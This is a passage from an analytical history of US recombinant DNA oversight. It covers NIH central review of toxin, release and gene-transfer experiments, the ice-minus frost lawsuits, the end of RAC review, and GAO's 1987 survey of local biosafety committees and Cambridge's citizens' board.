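The difference in scale may be part of the reason. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson described about half a dozen leading British laboratories in the years before the controversy, whereas by far the largest number of molecular biologists worked in the United States. A national body could more easily keep track of a small community. GMAG's membership may also have mattered, because representatives of laboratory employees had their own reasons to want outsiders to know what went on in the laboratory.

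## What NIH continued to review

Around 1981, about 3 percent of permitted recombinant DNA experiments still needed NIH's approval before they could begin. Some involved a known hazard, such as the gene for a lethal toxin. Others were too new for any existing rule to cover, or would have effects outside the laboratory, where containment could not control them. NIH later stopped reviewing several of these classes, but did not always hand them over to local committees.

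| Experiment | Reason for central review | What became of NIH's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning genes for the most potent toxins | Known hazard | NIH kept it |
| Giving microbes drug resistance they do not acquire naturally | Known hazard | NIH kept it |
| Growing more than 10 liters of culture | Larger numbers of organisms | Passed to local committees by 1983 |
| Deliberate release | Effects outside the laboratory | Passed to regulatory agencies from the mid-1980s |
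| Gene transfer into people | Novelty, and risk to patients | Passed to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1995 and 1997 |

### Toxins and drug resistance

An experiment needs NIH's approval if the cloned gene makes a toxin with an LD50 (the dose that kills half of a group of test animals) below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. That would be 7 micrograms for a 70-kilogram person, assuming that people are as sensitive as the animals. NIH (1998) gave the botulinum, tetanus and diphtheria toxins as examples, along with a nerve toxin from *Shigella dysenteriae*, a bacterium that causes dysentery. The Guidelines set no standard containment level for these experiments, so NIH's staff chose one for each, with advice from outside experts.

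In 1983, researchers at the Uniformed Services University of the Health Sciences, a medical school for the armed forces, sought to clone the gene for the dysentery toxin. The RAC approved the work at P4, the highest level of containment. In February 1984, the researchers asked to do it at the lower P2 level. Supporters said the research was vital to developing a vaccine. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who opposed genetic engineering, said it could lead to biological weapons and should wait for a formal study of its effect on arms control. According to *Watch on human experiments*, the RAC voted for P2 by 9 to 5, with 4 abstentions. The vote was only advice to the director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, who generally declined recommendations that split the committee this way.

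The university's local committee could not have looked up the answer to this question, because no level was listed. A committee at a military medical school would also have struggled to reassure anyone worried about weapons. By 1994 toxin experiments no longer needed full RAC review, but NIH has not delegated their approval to local committees. NIH's *FAQ's on Toxin Experiments* still lists the dysentery toxin among those that require NIH approval.

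The rule on drug resistance protects drugs used in people, animals and crops. It sensibly covers only traits that microbes do not acquire naturally. If a microbe already picks up a resistance gene in hospitals or on farms, inserting the same gene in a laboratory adds little danger. New resistance is more worrying, because the drug kills the resistant strain's competitors when a patient takes it.

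NIH classes these transfers as "Major Actions", which need the Director's approval. A later edition of the Guidelines lets NIH's staff office and the local committee clear further experiments of the same kind once NIH has approved one.

### Large cultures

The 10-liter limit addressed quantity, since a tank holds far more bacteria than a flask and a leak could release more of them. The organism is the same, so NIH could write general rules for large cultures more easily than for toxins. According to NIH's *Appendix K-I. Selection of Physical Containment Levels*, the containment level for a large culture follows from the level that the Guidelines set for the experiment itself, so a local committee could work it out without asking NIH. NIH calls the least strict of the four large-scale levels "Good Large Scale Practices". The appendix also describes a health program for workers, with regular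 physical examinations, stored blood serum and an investigation of any unusual or prolonged illness.

### The frost experiment

NIH had banned deliberate release in 1976, but the 1978 revision let the Director make exceptions after getting the RAC's advice and inviting public comment. The stated reason was to allow experiments with a compelling purpose, such as measuring risk. Fredrickson declined to limit exceptions to risk studies and referred the question of clearer standards to the RAC. NIH still had no written standards when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered the matter, according to its opinion in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984).

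NIH nevertheless approved three releases. In August 1981 it let Ronald Davis of Stanford field-test corn with altered DNA, which he hoped would store more protein. In April 1983 it let John Sanford of Cornell test whether pollen could carry recombinant DNA into tomato and tobacco plants. Practical problems prevented both tests.

The third proposal came from Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley. A bacterium that commonly lives on leaves causes frost to form on them at relatively mild temperatures. Lindow and Panopoulos altered its DNA to remove this effect. They planned to spray the new "ice-minus" strain on potatoes, tomatoes and beans, hoping it would displace the natural strain and protect the plants. Similar, apparently harmless mutants already occurred in nature in small numbers, but the scientists expected theirs to be more stable. *The Rutabaga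 That Ate Pittsburgh* (Vandenbergh, 1986), a law review note on regulating such releases, cited an estimate that lowering the temperature at which frost forms could save growers of citrus and other crops $1 billion to $3 billion a year.

Lindow and Panopoulos applied in September 1982 to use six sites. NIH invited public comment and received none. At the RAC's October meeting, members raised concerns about the number of sites, the lack of information and possible effects on rainfall. The committee recommended approval by only 7 to 5, with 2 abstentions, and the Director postponed his decision. The scientists then proposed a single site, which the RAC endorsed 19 to 0 in April 1983. The Director approved it on June 1.

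Central review had been useful up to this point, because doubts on the committee had led to a smaller experiment. But in September 1983, Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends, two environmental groups and two individuals sued NIH, arguing that it had not studied the environmental effects as the National Environmental Policy Act required. In February 1984, while the case was pending, the staff of a House subcommittee described releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk". They doubted that the RAC had the expertise to assess the environmental hazards and wanted NIH to stop approving releases until an interagency panel could review each one.

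### The injunction and the appeal

On May 16, 1984, about nine days before the scientists planned to start, Judge John Sirica blocked the California experiment and barred NIH from approving any other release at an institution that had to follow its rules. He objected to NIH's procedure and said he was not competent to settle the scientific questions. He also praised the university for waiting until the courts had resolved its legal position.

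The lack of standards troubled him most. As far as he could tell, a proposal passed if the Director and, "hopefully, at least a majority" of the committee favored it. NIH also had not prepared an environmental assessment, the short document that an agency uses to decide whether it needs a full impact statement. The university called the demand for one a "fit of formalism" and said the RAC's minutes were enough. The plaintiffs replied with questions the RAC had apparently never raised, such as whether it was wise to test the bacteria on potatoes in a district that grew them commercially.

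NIH could not rely on its 1978 victory in *Mack v. Califano* either. Sirica noted that the court in that case had approved rules meant to keep recombinant organisms inside the laboratory, and had given weight to their prohibitions. NIH had since changed the rules to allow exceptions to the ban on release.

On February 27, 1985, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order against the California experiment but lifted the general ban on approvals. The judges decided that NIH could meet its legal duty by examining each release properly, but that it should at least consider a broader study of releases as a group.

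According to the D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the judges then looked for evidence that NIH had considered what would happen if the bacteria spread, and found one sentence in the RAC's minutes. In it, the RAC's reviewer conceded that insects or air currents might carry some bacteria to nearby sites, but said that few living cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. The reviewer had taken the sentence almost word for word from the scientists' application.

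The university pointed out that ice-minus mutants made with chemicals had done no known harm. But Lindow and Panopoulos had told NIH that their engineered strain would be more stable and compete better than the chemical mutants, so the chemical mutants' record was weak evidence that the engineered strain would be harmless.

Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but was more sympathetic to NIH. He could understand the unanimous vote, because the new bacteria were substantially the same as some that already lived in the area. He thought a proper assessment was needed mainly to satisfy a public easily frightened by new science. He also blamed the Foundation for ignoring NIH's invitation to comment and then suing, and feared that such lawsuits could cripple genetic engineering.

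MacKinnon may have been right about the bacteria, but the court's decision depended only on whether NIH had examined the danger they might pose.

The sentence in the minutes also shows how the RAC's experience shaped its review. For a laboratory experiment, it is reassuring that few cells will escape and that most of those will die. NIH's 1976 risk analysis had started with the chance of escape, and the early rules had favored hosts that survived poorly outdoors. In the frost experiment, the scientists were releasing the bacteria on purpose and wanted them to outcompete the natural strain. The risk therefore depended on what a successful new strain would do to other plants, insects and neighboring farms. That is a question for ecologists, but scientists and physicians from other fields dominated the RAC. Sirica had been reluctant to rule its membership inadequate, partly because NIH was already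 trying to broaden it. Sending the decision to local committees would not have helped, since they generally lacked ecologists too.

### Other agencies take over releases

Sirica's order did not apply to private companies. He saw no basis for an injunction against them because their participation was voluntary. Vandenbergh quotes critics who called this a "gaping loophole". The president of Advanced Genetic Sciences, which sponsored Lindow's work, predicted that scientists might leave universities for industry or go abroad.

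The company had already sent NIH its own proposal for a similar experiment. In February 1984 the RAC planned to discuss it partly in private to protect trade secrets, but Rifkin obtained a court order that stopped the session because NIH had not given proper public notice. The Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, reported that another judge ruled in June 1985 that NIH could keep reviewing companies' proposals but did not have to.

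Meanwhile the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was claiming authority over releases. In November 1985 it approved the company's plan to spray the ice-minus strain on 2,400 strawberry plants. Rifkin's foundation sued again and lost in March 1986, when Judge Thomas Hogan held that EPA's permit complied with the federal pesticide law, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986).

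The judges in the two cases were reviewing different agencies under different laws. EPA had a statute on pesticides and years of experience with natural microbes that kill pests. NIH had neither a statute on releases nor standards of its own, so it was much harder for a court to tell whether NIH had done its job. Vandenbergh, by contrast, saw the two outcomes as inconsistent because the experiments were nearly identical, and blamed inadequate regulatory guidelines.

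In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the products of genetic engineering among existing agencies and mostly used existing laws. EPA took the lead on releases of engineered microbes and left engineered plants and animals to other agencies. It planned to use two statutes:

- **The pesticide law** covered microbes meant to control pests. Companies could normally test a pesticide on up to 10 acres without a permit, but EPA now required notice before any field test of a microbial pesticide, because microbes can multiply and spread.
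- **The Toxic Substances Control Act** covered most other commercial microbes, which EPA treated as chemical substances. A company had to give 90 days' notice before making a microbe that combined DNA from different genera (groups of related species).

The second law exempted small quantities made for research, which would have left many companies' field tests unreviewed. EPA proposed to end the exemption for living microbes released outdoors. Vandenbergh doubted that the proposal was legal, because it turned "small quantity" into "no quantity", and he expected companies to challenge it. He also wanted the government to keep a central database of every release so that regulators could learn from earlier ones. NIH had stopped keeping a central record of laboratory experiments in 1980.

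An earlier draft of the framework included a national board with power to review the agencies' procedures. After industry objected to a second layer of review, the government replaced the board with a committee that could only coordinate and advise. NIH had a seat on the committee but no longer led. By 1994 the Guidelines let experiments that normally required NIH's approval proceed without it if another federal agency with jurisdiction had cleared them. This did not apply to some experiments on people.

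### Gene transfer into people

NIH prepared much more carefully for gene transfer, the practice of putting recombinant DNA into a person, usually to treat a disease. In *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021) trace the RAC's role in reviewing such experiments to *Splicing Life*, the 1982 report of the President's Commission on Bioethics. In April 1983 the RAC agreed to help NIH respond to the report. A working group recommended that the RAC review gene transfer experiments, the full RAC endorsed the plan in February 1984, and the NIH Director approved it that April.

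The panel that would review the proposals first met in October 1984. Its 15 members were four laboratory scientists, three clinicians, three ethicists, three lawyers and two experts on public policy. One of the ethicists, LeRoy Walters, co-wrote the 2021 history. NIH had therefore assembled reviewers with relevant expertise before any proposal arrived, which it had not done for releases.

The panel wrote the "Points to Consider", a list of questions that researchers would have to answer. It also had to decide what to do about germ-line changes, which alter reproductive cells and so pass to a patient's children. Over lunch on April 1, 1985, three members drafted a short passage saying that the RAC would consider treatments that altered only a patient's other cells, known as somatic cells, but would not "at present" consider germ-line changes. With small revisions, this passage remained NIH's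 policy until 2019.

Some members of Congress wanted a new federal agency for human genetics. Walters and colleagues think the RAC's offer to review the experiments prevented its creation, much as NIH's early Guidelines had helped make a law on laboratory research seem less necessary.

The RAC reviewed its first human protocol in 1989, and NIH approved the first gene therapy experiment in 1990. Each proposal then went through the specialist subcommittee, the full RAC and the NIH Director. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) lists the changes that followed:

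- In 1992 NIH merged the subcommittee into the RAC.
- In 1993 RAC members began reviewing single-patient experiments in writing between meetings.
- In 1994 NIH extended written review by a few members to familiar, low-risk kinds of trial, which its staff could then approve.
- In 1995 trials that used no new delivery method and treated no new disease stopped going to the RAC. Only FDA had to approve them.

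This resembles the relaxation of the rules for *E. coli* K-12, because familiar classes of experiment left central review one at a time. But most of the decision moved to FDA, another federal agency, which had the legal authority over new treatments that NIH lacked. Local committees continued to check safety.

In July 1996 the NIH Director proposed to abolish the RAC and leave all approvals to FDA. Of the 61 written comments that took a position on abolishing the committee, 41 opposed it. Twenty-three comments favored ending the committee's approval of individual trials and 24 opposed it. All 11 industry comments on that question were in favor, and all six from patient and consumer groups were against.

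Supporters thought it wasteful for two agencies to approve the same trial. Opponents said that FDA did not routinely consider ethics, and that it could ignore the RAC's advice if NIH had no approval to withhold. The Director worried that people took NIH's approval on safety grounds as an endorsement of the science, even when a trial was badly designed.

NIH decided to keep the RAC but reduce it from 25 members to 15 and limit it to public discussion of novel trials. The 1997 Guidelines confirmed that the committee was now only advisory.

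### The end of RAC review in 2019

In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene transfer trial, and investigators found several failures of oversight. The National Academies' *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) records that in 2000 NIH moved the RAC's review ahead of the local reviews. Local committees could then read the RAC's advice before deciding, but NIH did not take back the power to approve trials.

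The same National Academies study recommended that the RAC review only truly novel protocols. NIH adopted this recommendation in 2016, and from then on local biosafety committees and institutional review boards, which protect human research subjects, decided whether a trial needed RAC review. They were to consider whether the trial posed an unknown risk, relied on animal or laboratory models of unknown value, or used a delivery method with little-known toxic effects. The NIH Director could also refer a trial that raised serious scientific or ethical concerns. Only about 1 percent of protocols went to the RAC under this system, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026). One of them, in June 2016, was for the first trial of immune cells edited with CRISPR, a tool for making precise changes to DNA.

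The low figure could mean that few trials were novel, or that local reviewers seldom asked for help. During the 2018 consultation on ending RAC review altogether, one commenter suggested that RAC members might have chosen more trials for review if NIH had let them.

NIH ended the reviews on April 26, 2019, mainly because researchers had to send protocols, amendments, annual reports and reports of serious harm to both NIH and FDA. No other kind of clinical research required this. NIH (2019) argued that gene transfer was no longer unusual enough to justify the duplication.

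Some commenters replied that local committees lacked the expertise to review these trials and had relied on the RAC's public discussions for guidance. NIH answered that local committees had always reviewed every trial, whether or not the RAC did, and could bring in outside experts if needed. It said that claiming the committees could not manage without the RAC undermined their authority. NIH's answer accurately describes the committees' duties, but it is not evidence that they could carry them out well.

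The duplication argument is strong for safety reports, because two agencies were collecting the same information. It is weaker for the RAC's public meetings, because FDA receives applications confidentially and, as Finch and Gostin note, has no power to decide questions of values. NIH also stopped updating its public database of gene transfer trials. The database held more detail than the general government register, and some local committees wanted to keep using it.

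NIH promised to continue public discussion in a renamed committee, the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which would discuss new biotechnologies in general instead of individual trials. Walters and colleagues thought this left a gap in the review of heritable changes to human DNA. They proposed that a bioethics commission appointed by the president evaluate any such proposal in public while a regulatory agency reviewed the technical side. The commission would have little to evaluate for now, because Congress has barred FDA from considering these applications since 2016.

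The successor committee lasted six years. In May 2025 its members learned that the government was closing it as part of an efficiency drive, and it held its last meeting that September. Gostin had chaired the National Academies study that recommended fewer RAC reviews, but he and Finch now argue for a new public body or a reformed version of the old one. They say an advisory forum can hear from a wider range of people and is unlikely to slow research, since it does not have to approve anything. They concede that it is unlikely to be funded soon.

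## Who sat on local committees and how they decided

NIH had relied on local committees for about four decades when it stopped reviewing gene transfer trials in 2019. Leaving approvals to a committee makes sense only if its members understand the experiments, are willing to refuse a colleague, and discuss a proposal before they approve it. NIH's membership rules could help with expertise and, to a lesser degree, with independence, but they could not ensure that members discussed the proposals.

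### The membership rules

The Guidelines require each committee to have at least five members, who together must know enough about recombinant DNA technology to assess the risks of the research they review. Since December 1978, two must be outsiders, called unaffiliated members, who according to Talbot represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. NIH has kept both minimums, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (Resnik, 2024).

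The Guidelines also recommended that a committee include a laboratory technician, people who knew about containment and biological safety, and people who knew about law, professional standards, community attitudes and the environment. In 1976 the NIH Director had said that a committee should be "sufficiently qualified through the experience, expertise, and diversity of its membership" to earn respect for its advice.

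Institutions appointed and paid for their own committees. According to NIH's *IBCs in a Changing Research Landscape*, the summary of a 2001 conference, faculty and officials of a university or medical school made up most of a typical early committee. On a committee of five, the minimum size, the three members from the institution could outvote the two from outside.

Insiders are not always lenient, however. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Regulatory Environment for Science* (1986) noted that insiders dominated committees of this kind, but it also described a university whose safety practices were generally at least as strict as the government's. The university had nine standing safety committees, including one for biohazards, and would not approve a grant until the relevant committee had approved the research. Its faculty had often helped develop the federal rules, so they had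 some stake in seeing them work.

### The studies of 1982 and 1984

Diana Dutton and John Hochheimer studied 20 committees in California and published their findings in *Nature* in 1982. Two years later Philip Bereano published a more general critique of the system. Briggle summarized both in the encyclopedia article *Institutional Biosafety Committees*.

Dutton and Hochheimer found that the committees' performance varied greatly. They thought some met too seldom or too informally to do their job properly. They also concluded that the committees did little to involve the public, partly because many lacked the resources.

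Bereano objected mainly to how the system was designed. He argued that the scientists whom the Guidelines regulated had largely written them, and so had defined the committees' task narrowly. Recombinant DNA scientists then dominated many of the committees, which he thought led to a narrow idea of risk and a general hostility to regulation. Yet he agreed with Dutton and Hochheimer that the committees were a promising experiment in having scientists and laypeople regulate a technology together.

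Dutton and Hochheimer studied a small sample, twenty committees in one state, only a few years after NIH began requiring outside members. Bereano's argument is harder to test, because a danger that all the specialists on a committee overlook will not appear in its minutes. But his claim about who sat on the committees is easy to check against membership lists.

Briggle found few later evaluations of the committees and thought the shortage made many criticisms of them hard to substantiate. The variation that Dutton and Hochheimer described seems to have lasted. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper based on national surveys, interviews and workshops, called US biosafety practice "fragmented, uneven, and highly dependent on institutional resources and expertise". ABSA International (2026), the biosafety profession's association,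 told NIH that it supported "empowering and professionalizing" the committees and their administrators.

### GAO's survey

The largest study of local committees was GAO's 1987 survey. A House committee had asked whether the existing local committees could certify that research complied with federal policy. The House committee was especially concerned about the release of engineered organisms.

GAO conducted 20 interviews with committee chairs and other authorities to help design a questionnaire, which it sent in May 1987 to the chairs of all 312 committees registered with NIH. It received 261 replies, or 84 percent. Of these, 205 came from what GAO called the public sector, mostly universities and research institutes, and 56 came from companies. GAO also examined the membership records on file at NIH.

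GAO promised the chairs confidentiality, which probably made them more candid. But they were still judging their own committees, and the 51 who did not reply may have run less active ones. The company figures are also biased because they cover only companies that had registered a committee, presumably the more conscientious ones.

### What the members knew

The membership records largely support Bereano's claim about composition. Members with a background in genetic engineering still predominated in 1987, although less than before. GAO compared the membership of 30 committees with what it had been in 1978 and found fewer microbiologists and biochemists and more scientists from related fields.

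For most laboratory work, a committee most needed members with experience in genetic engineering. Someone who has cloned genes can tell whether an investigator has described the host and vector correctly, and whether the insert might include something dangerous. In the public sector, 83 percent of chairs rated a background in genetic engineering as very important for members from the institution, and 79 percent said the same of biological safety.

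Committees had less expertise in other fields than their chairs wanted, and GAO found the largest gaps in physical containment, epidemiology, ecology and large-scale fermentation. The gap in physical containment is the most surprising, because checking laboratories was among the committees' oldest duties. An expert on plasmids may not know whether a room's ventilation works. Many institutions could ask a biological safety officer, but 24 percent of public-sector chairs said their institution had none.

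Technicians were also largely missing. Only 24 percent of public-sector committees and 22 percent of company committees covered all the recommended kinds of expertise, and the others fell short mainly because they lacked technicians. Technicians handle the organisms every day, know which precautions people skip when they are busy, and are among the first people an accident would harm.

The gap between the expertise chairs valued and the expertise committees had was widest in ecology. Although 45 percent of chairs called it very or moderately important to have an ecologist from the institution, only one committee had one. Lacking an ecologist mattered little for a committee that reviewed only contained laboratory work, and about 70 percent of the chairs saw little need to change their membership because they did not expect to review any releases into the environment.

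The chairs who might have to review releases were more confident than the evidence warranted. Thirty-eight expected release proposals within two years or could not rule them out, and 27 of these thought their committees had the necessary expertise. But officials at NIH, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Agricultural Research Service told GAO that committees probably or definitely lacked it. Some of the 27 may have had good plant scientists on their committees or planned to consult an ecologist, but the RAC had a similar gap in its membership when it ran into trouble over the frost experiment.

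### How often they met

The monthly meetings that the Office of Technology Assessment described in 1981 were no longer usual by 1987, if they ever had been. Only 5 percent of public-sector chairs said their full committee had met more than ten times in the previous 24 months to discuss recombinant DNA, and 25 percent said it had not met at all.

The table gives GAO's main findings on meetings and decisions. The number of chairs who answered varied from question to question.

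| What the chairs reported | Public sector | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| No full meeting on recombinant DNA in 24 months | 25% | 9% |
| One or two full meetings in 24 months | 38% | 39% |
| Full meetings decided more than half of the proposals | 48% | 72% |
| The chair alone decided more than half of the proposals | 20% | 8% |
| More than half of the proposals approved without changes | 81% | 72% |
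| Changes required at least some of the time | 73% | 80% |
| Approval denied rarely, if ever | 93% | 98% |

Many committees rarely met because they had little to review. Among public-sector committees, 13 percent had reviewed no recombinant DNA proposals in the past year, and another 40 percent had reviewed between one and five. NIH had exempted most recombinant DNA work by then, so two meetings a year might have been enough.

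However, a lack of proposals cannot explain all the committees that never met. If 25 percent of public-sector committees held no full meeting in two years and only 13 percent had no proposals in the second year, then at least 12 percent reviewed proposals without meeting.

Some committees also voted by mail or telephone, and in 44 percent of public-sector committees the chair decided at least some proposals alone. A mail vote lets every member object, but members don't hear one another's objections and so can't reconsider in response. When the chair decides alone, the membership rules have little effect, because neither the safety expert nor the two outsiders take part.

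A decision by the chair alone is easier to defend in simple cases. If chairs counted experiments that required only notice, some of the decisions they made alone may have meant just reading and filing a notice. Many committees also prepared carefully for their meetings. In 47 percent of the public-sector committees, the chair always or usually had some members study proposals before the full committee considered them.

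Companies' committees met more often than public-sector ones and made more of their decisions in full meetings, although they tended to review fewer proposals. In the past year, 70 percent of them had reviewed five or fewer, against 53 percent in the public sector. Companies may find it easier to get their employees into one room, and they have more reason to want a record of proper review in case of a lawsuit. It is also possible that less careful companies had not registered.

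### Why they seldom refused

Ninety-three percent of public-sector chairs said that their committees rarely or never denied approval, and the other 7 percent said that theirs sometimes did. One natural reading is that scientists were approving their friends' experiments and expected the same treatment in return. Of the public-sector chairs, 55 percent were leading recombinant DNA research themselves, so they had reason to want an easy process.

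But a careful committee would also refuse few proposals if most were safe, and there is good evidence that they were. At 67 percent of public-sector institutions, more than half of the recombinant DNA research took place at BL1, the lowest level of containment. About 70 percent had no BL3 laboratory or had not used one for this work since the start of 1986. The most dangerous experiments also needed NIH's approval, which would have discouraged reckless proposals.

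The Guidelines also made refusals rare because they allowed most experiments at some level of containment. A committee that disliked a proposal could usually ask for a better laboratory, a weaker host or more training instead of rejecting it. In the public sector, 73 percent of chairs said that their committees approved proposals with modifications at least some of the time, and 19 percent said that their committees had held an appreciable share of the research to stricter containment than the Guidelines required.

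Investigators and committee members often talked informally as well. Among public-sector chairs, 84 percent reported that an investigator and a committee member had consulted in the previous two years as a way of getting researchers to comply. If a member tells a colleague that a plan will not pass, the colleague can fix it before submitting it, and no refusal appears in the records. At 71 percent of company committees, investigators attended most of the meetings and could settle problems there.

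Over two years, 95 percent of public-sector committees received no complaint from an investigator about how they had classified an experiment. The lack of complaints could mean that the committees were reasonable, or that they seldom asked for anything inconvenient.

Proposals to release engineered organisms, which were riskier or less familiar, are a better test of whether committees could reject work. Only 13 committees in the survey had reviewed such proposals, six in the public sector and seven at companies. Two of the six public-sector committees had rejected at least one, and two had referred one to another body without deciding. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that university committees could reject proposals when they had more reason to.

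None of the seven company committees had rejected a release. The proposals they reviewed may have been better prepared, or managers may have dropped the weak ones earlier. It might also have been harder for a company's committee to stop a product the company had invested in than for a university's committee to stop one professor's experiment.

The low rate of refusal is therefore poor evidence of weak review. The findings on meetings are more worrying, because they show that some committees did not deliberate at all. GAO cautioned that the research's good safety record did not necessarily reflect how well the committees worked, since many scientists already thought the technique posed little danger. GAO compared the committees' procedures with the Guidelines. A more direct test would have been to give independent experts a sample of approved proposals and see how often they disagreed with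 the approvals.

### The outside members

Ninety-three percent of public-sector committees and 98 percent of company committees had the required two unaffiliated members. A working group had suggested dropping the detailed membership rules in 1981, but GAO found that 76 percent of chairs would keep places for outsiders even if NIH stopped requiring them.

About 70 percent of all committee chairs credited the outsiders with each of three benefits: raising the community's concerns, suggesting worthwhile improvements to the review process, and helping members judge their colleagues' proposals impartially. Few chairs thought the outsiders threatened trade secrets, even at companies, where 24 percent did. Most chairs did not think they spent too much time explaining technical matters to the outsiders.

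The chairs were less impressed by outsiders' scientific contributions. In the public sector, 42 percent said outsiders sometimes raised scientific issues that nobody else would have covered, and 44 percent agreed that outsiders had contributed very little to the review process. But 75 percent would definitely or probably have kept the places for outsiders, so at least 19 percent wanted to keep those places despite thinking that outsiders had contributed very little. These chairs may have valued outsiders mainly for reassuring the community.

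Company chairs rated outside members more highly. Of these chairs, 63 percent said outsiders raised new scientific issues, and only 32 percent said they contributed very little. This may be partly because companies decided more of their proposals in full meetings. An outsider who votes by mail, or hears about a decision after the chair has made it, has little chance to contribute.

GAO did not survey the outsiders, so these opinions come from the people whose work the outsiders were supposed to check. A chair might also praise an outsider for being agreeable. Still, GAO had promised confidentiality, so chairs who found the outsiders a nuisance could have said so.

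The outsiders' backgrounds are a more serious problem. The most common was genetic engineering, which the Guidelines did not suggest and the chairs considered the least valuable background for an outside member. The chairs most wanted people from public health, but only about a quarter of committees had an outsider with that background. A geneticist from another university can understand any proposal and adds some independence, having no stake in the institution's grants. But such a member is likely to share the field's assumptions about which risks matter, as Bereano complained, and may know no more than the insiders about the neighbors' concerns.

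Recruitment may explain some of this, because 58 percent of public-sector chairs said community members were hard to replace. A scientist who already understands the work is easier to recruit than a nurse or shopkeeper who would have to learn it. Only 9 percent of public-sector committees announced their meetings publicly, and 85 percent never had a member of the public attend.

### The Cambridge citizens' board

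Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a very different kind of committee in 1976, a panel of residents. Harvard was planning to spend $380,000 on a P3 laboratory, and several of its own scientists objected to putting one in a densely populated area. Harvard's research policy committee agreed unanimously that the work should go ahead, as did a second Harvard committee made up entirely of scientists. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the dispute from a story in a local weekly newspaper, and the city council held hearings that June and July.

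The scientists who testified disagreed, and the Cambridge city council found the technical questions bewildering. It set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and let the city manager appoint its members. He chose no biologists because they had already taken sides. Talbot listed a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, a nurse, a social worker, a community worker, an engineer, a physician and a professor of urban policy. The Office of Technology Assessment counted eight members, half of them women, and identified the physician, a specialist in infectious diseases, as the member closest to being an expert.

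According to Talbot, none of the board's members knew anything about recombinant DNA when they were appointed. Between September and December they heard more than 75 hours of testimony. One member compared the board to a jury, which is a good comparison because the members listened to scientists on both sides and judged which arguments held up. Nobody asked them to calculate the risk themselves, and they could not have done so.

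In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research proceed, with extra safeguards and a permanent city committee to oversee it. The council made these recommendations law in February. The universities did not challenge the law in court, and the controversy soon died down. The halt to P3 work had little effect on the universities, because Harvard did not expect to finish its laboratory until the spring.

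The citizens' board reached nearly the same conclusion as Harvard's own committees, but it settled the dispute where they had not, apparently because residents could believe that its members had no stake in the outcome. Its decision also shows that laypeople with real power over research would not necessarily block it. The agreement with Harvard's committees does not prove that the board was right about the science.

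The city used the board again in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a facility there. This time the board worked with the city's permanent committee, and after several months they recommended tighter controls on commercial work. In April 1981 Cambridge began requiring a special permit for cultures of more than 10 liters and banned the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into drains, sewers or the air. NIH, by contrast, soon left the review of cultures that size to the companies' own committees.

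Cambridge relied more on experts a few years later, when it had to decide whether a consulting firm could test nerve and blister agents within the city. It wanted a full assessment of the risk, so it appointed a 16-member committee, ten of whom had advanced degrees in relevant fields, and hired a specialist to calculate what would happen in the worst case. Most of the committee found the risk unacceptable, and the city banned the five agents in question. Laypeople could weigh the arguments over recombinant DNA because experts on both sides had already developed them, but someone still had to calculate the risk of the chemical agents.

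The recombinant DNA board's experience suggests that members of a review committee can acquire much of the competence they need after they are appointed, if they have enough time and hear from people who disagree. Most local committees had neither the time nor the disagreement. A committee that met twice in two years for three hours each time would have spent six hours on recombinant DNA, while the board spent 75 hours in four months. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the board had to settle one large public question while local committees handled occasional, mostly routine proposals. Scientists on the committees also started with much more knowledge. About three-quarters of committees replaced few or no members in a typical year, so their members could learn on the job.

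The lack of opposing testimony is harder to excuse. The Cambridge board heard both from biologists who wanted to build the laboratory and from biologists who thought it was dangerous. A local committee usually heard only from the investigator, through a written proposal addressed to other specialists. In GAO's survey, 26 percent of public-sector chairs said their committees required investigators to write proposals so that nontechnical members could understand them.

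## Whether local committees knew of the research and could enforce the rules

Under the Guidelines, local committees relied on investigators to describe their work. If an investigator did not report an experiment, the committee would probably not find out unless a colleague or an inspector noticed it. The institution had to tell NIH who sat on the committee, report significant violations and accidents, and give the public the committee's minutes on request. After NIH stopped registering experiments in 1980, it had no list of its own to check these reports against.

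### What investigators told their committees

In its 1987 survey, GAO asked committee chairs how likely it was that non-exempt recombinant DNA research could take place at their institution without prior committee review. Thirty-five percent of public-sector chairs (71) and 26 percent of company chairs (14) thought it at least somewhat likely.

GAO presented these answers as a measure of research the committees did not know about, but the question was broader. A chair might have answered "somewhat likely" while thinking of experiments that required only notice to the committee, without suspecting anyone of breaking the rules. Most of the 35 percent chose "somewhat likely", and only 7 percent of public-sector chairs chose "very likely". The survey could also have understated the problem, because the 65 percent who saw no chance of unreviewed work could not have known about experiments nobody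 had mentioned to them.

For a 1985 report on agricultural biotechnology, GAO identified 25 universities where at least one researcher was considering releasing, within one to five years, an organism made with recombinant DNA. In 1987, the biosafety committee chairs at 16 of these universities said they had reviewed no such proposal and expected none in the next two years. At most 23 chairs could have answered, because two of the universities had not registered a committee with NIH.

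Researchers who consider a field test may never run it, and the lawsuits over the frost experiment gave them a reason to wait. But the chairs were looking ahead to mid-1989, about when the five years would end. Either many of the researchers had dropped or postponed their plans, or their committees had not heard about the plans. The figures cannot show which was more common.

Some experiments may have escaped review because an investigator honestly but wrongly concluded that they were exempt, and so had no reason to send the committee anything. The committee or its chair had the main responsibility for deciding whether an experiment was exempt at 70 percent of public-sector institutions, but the investigator had it at 19 percent.

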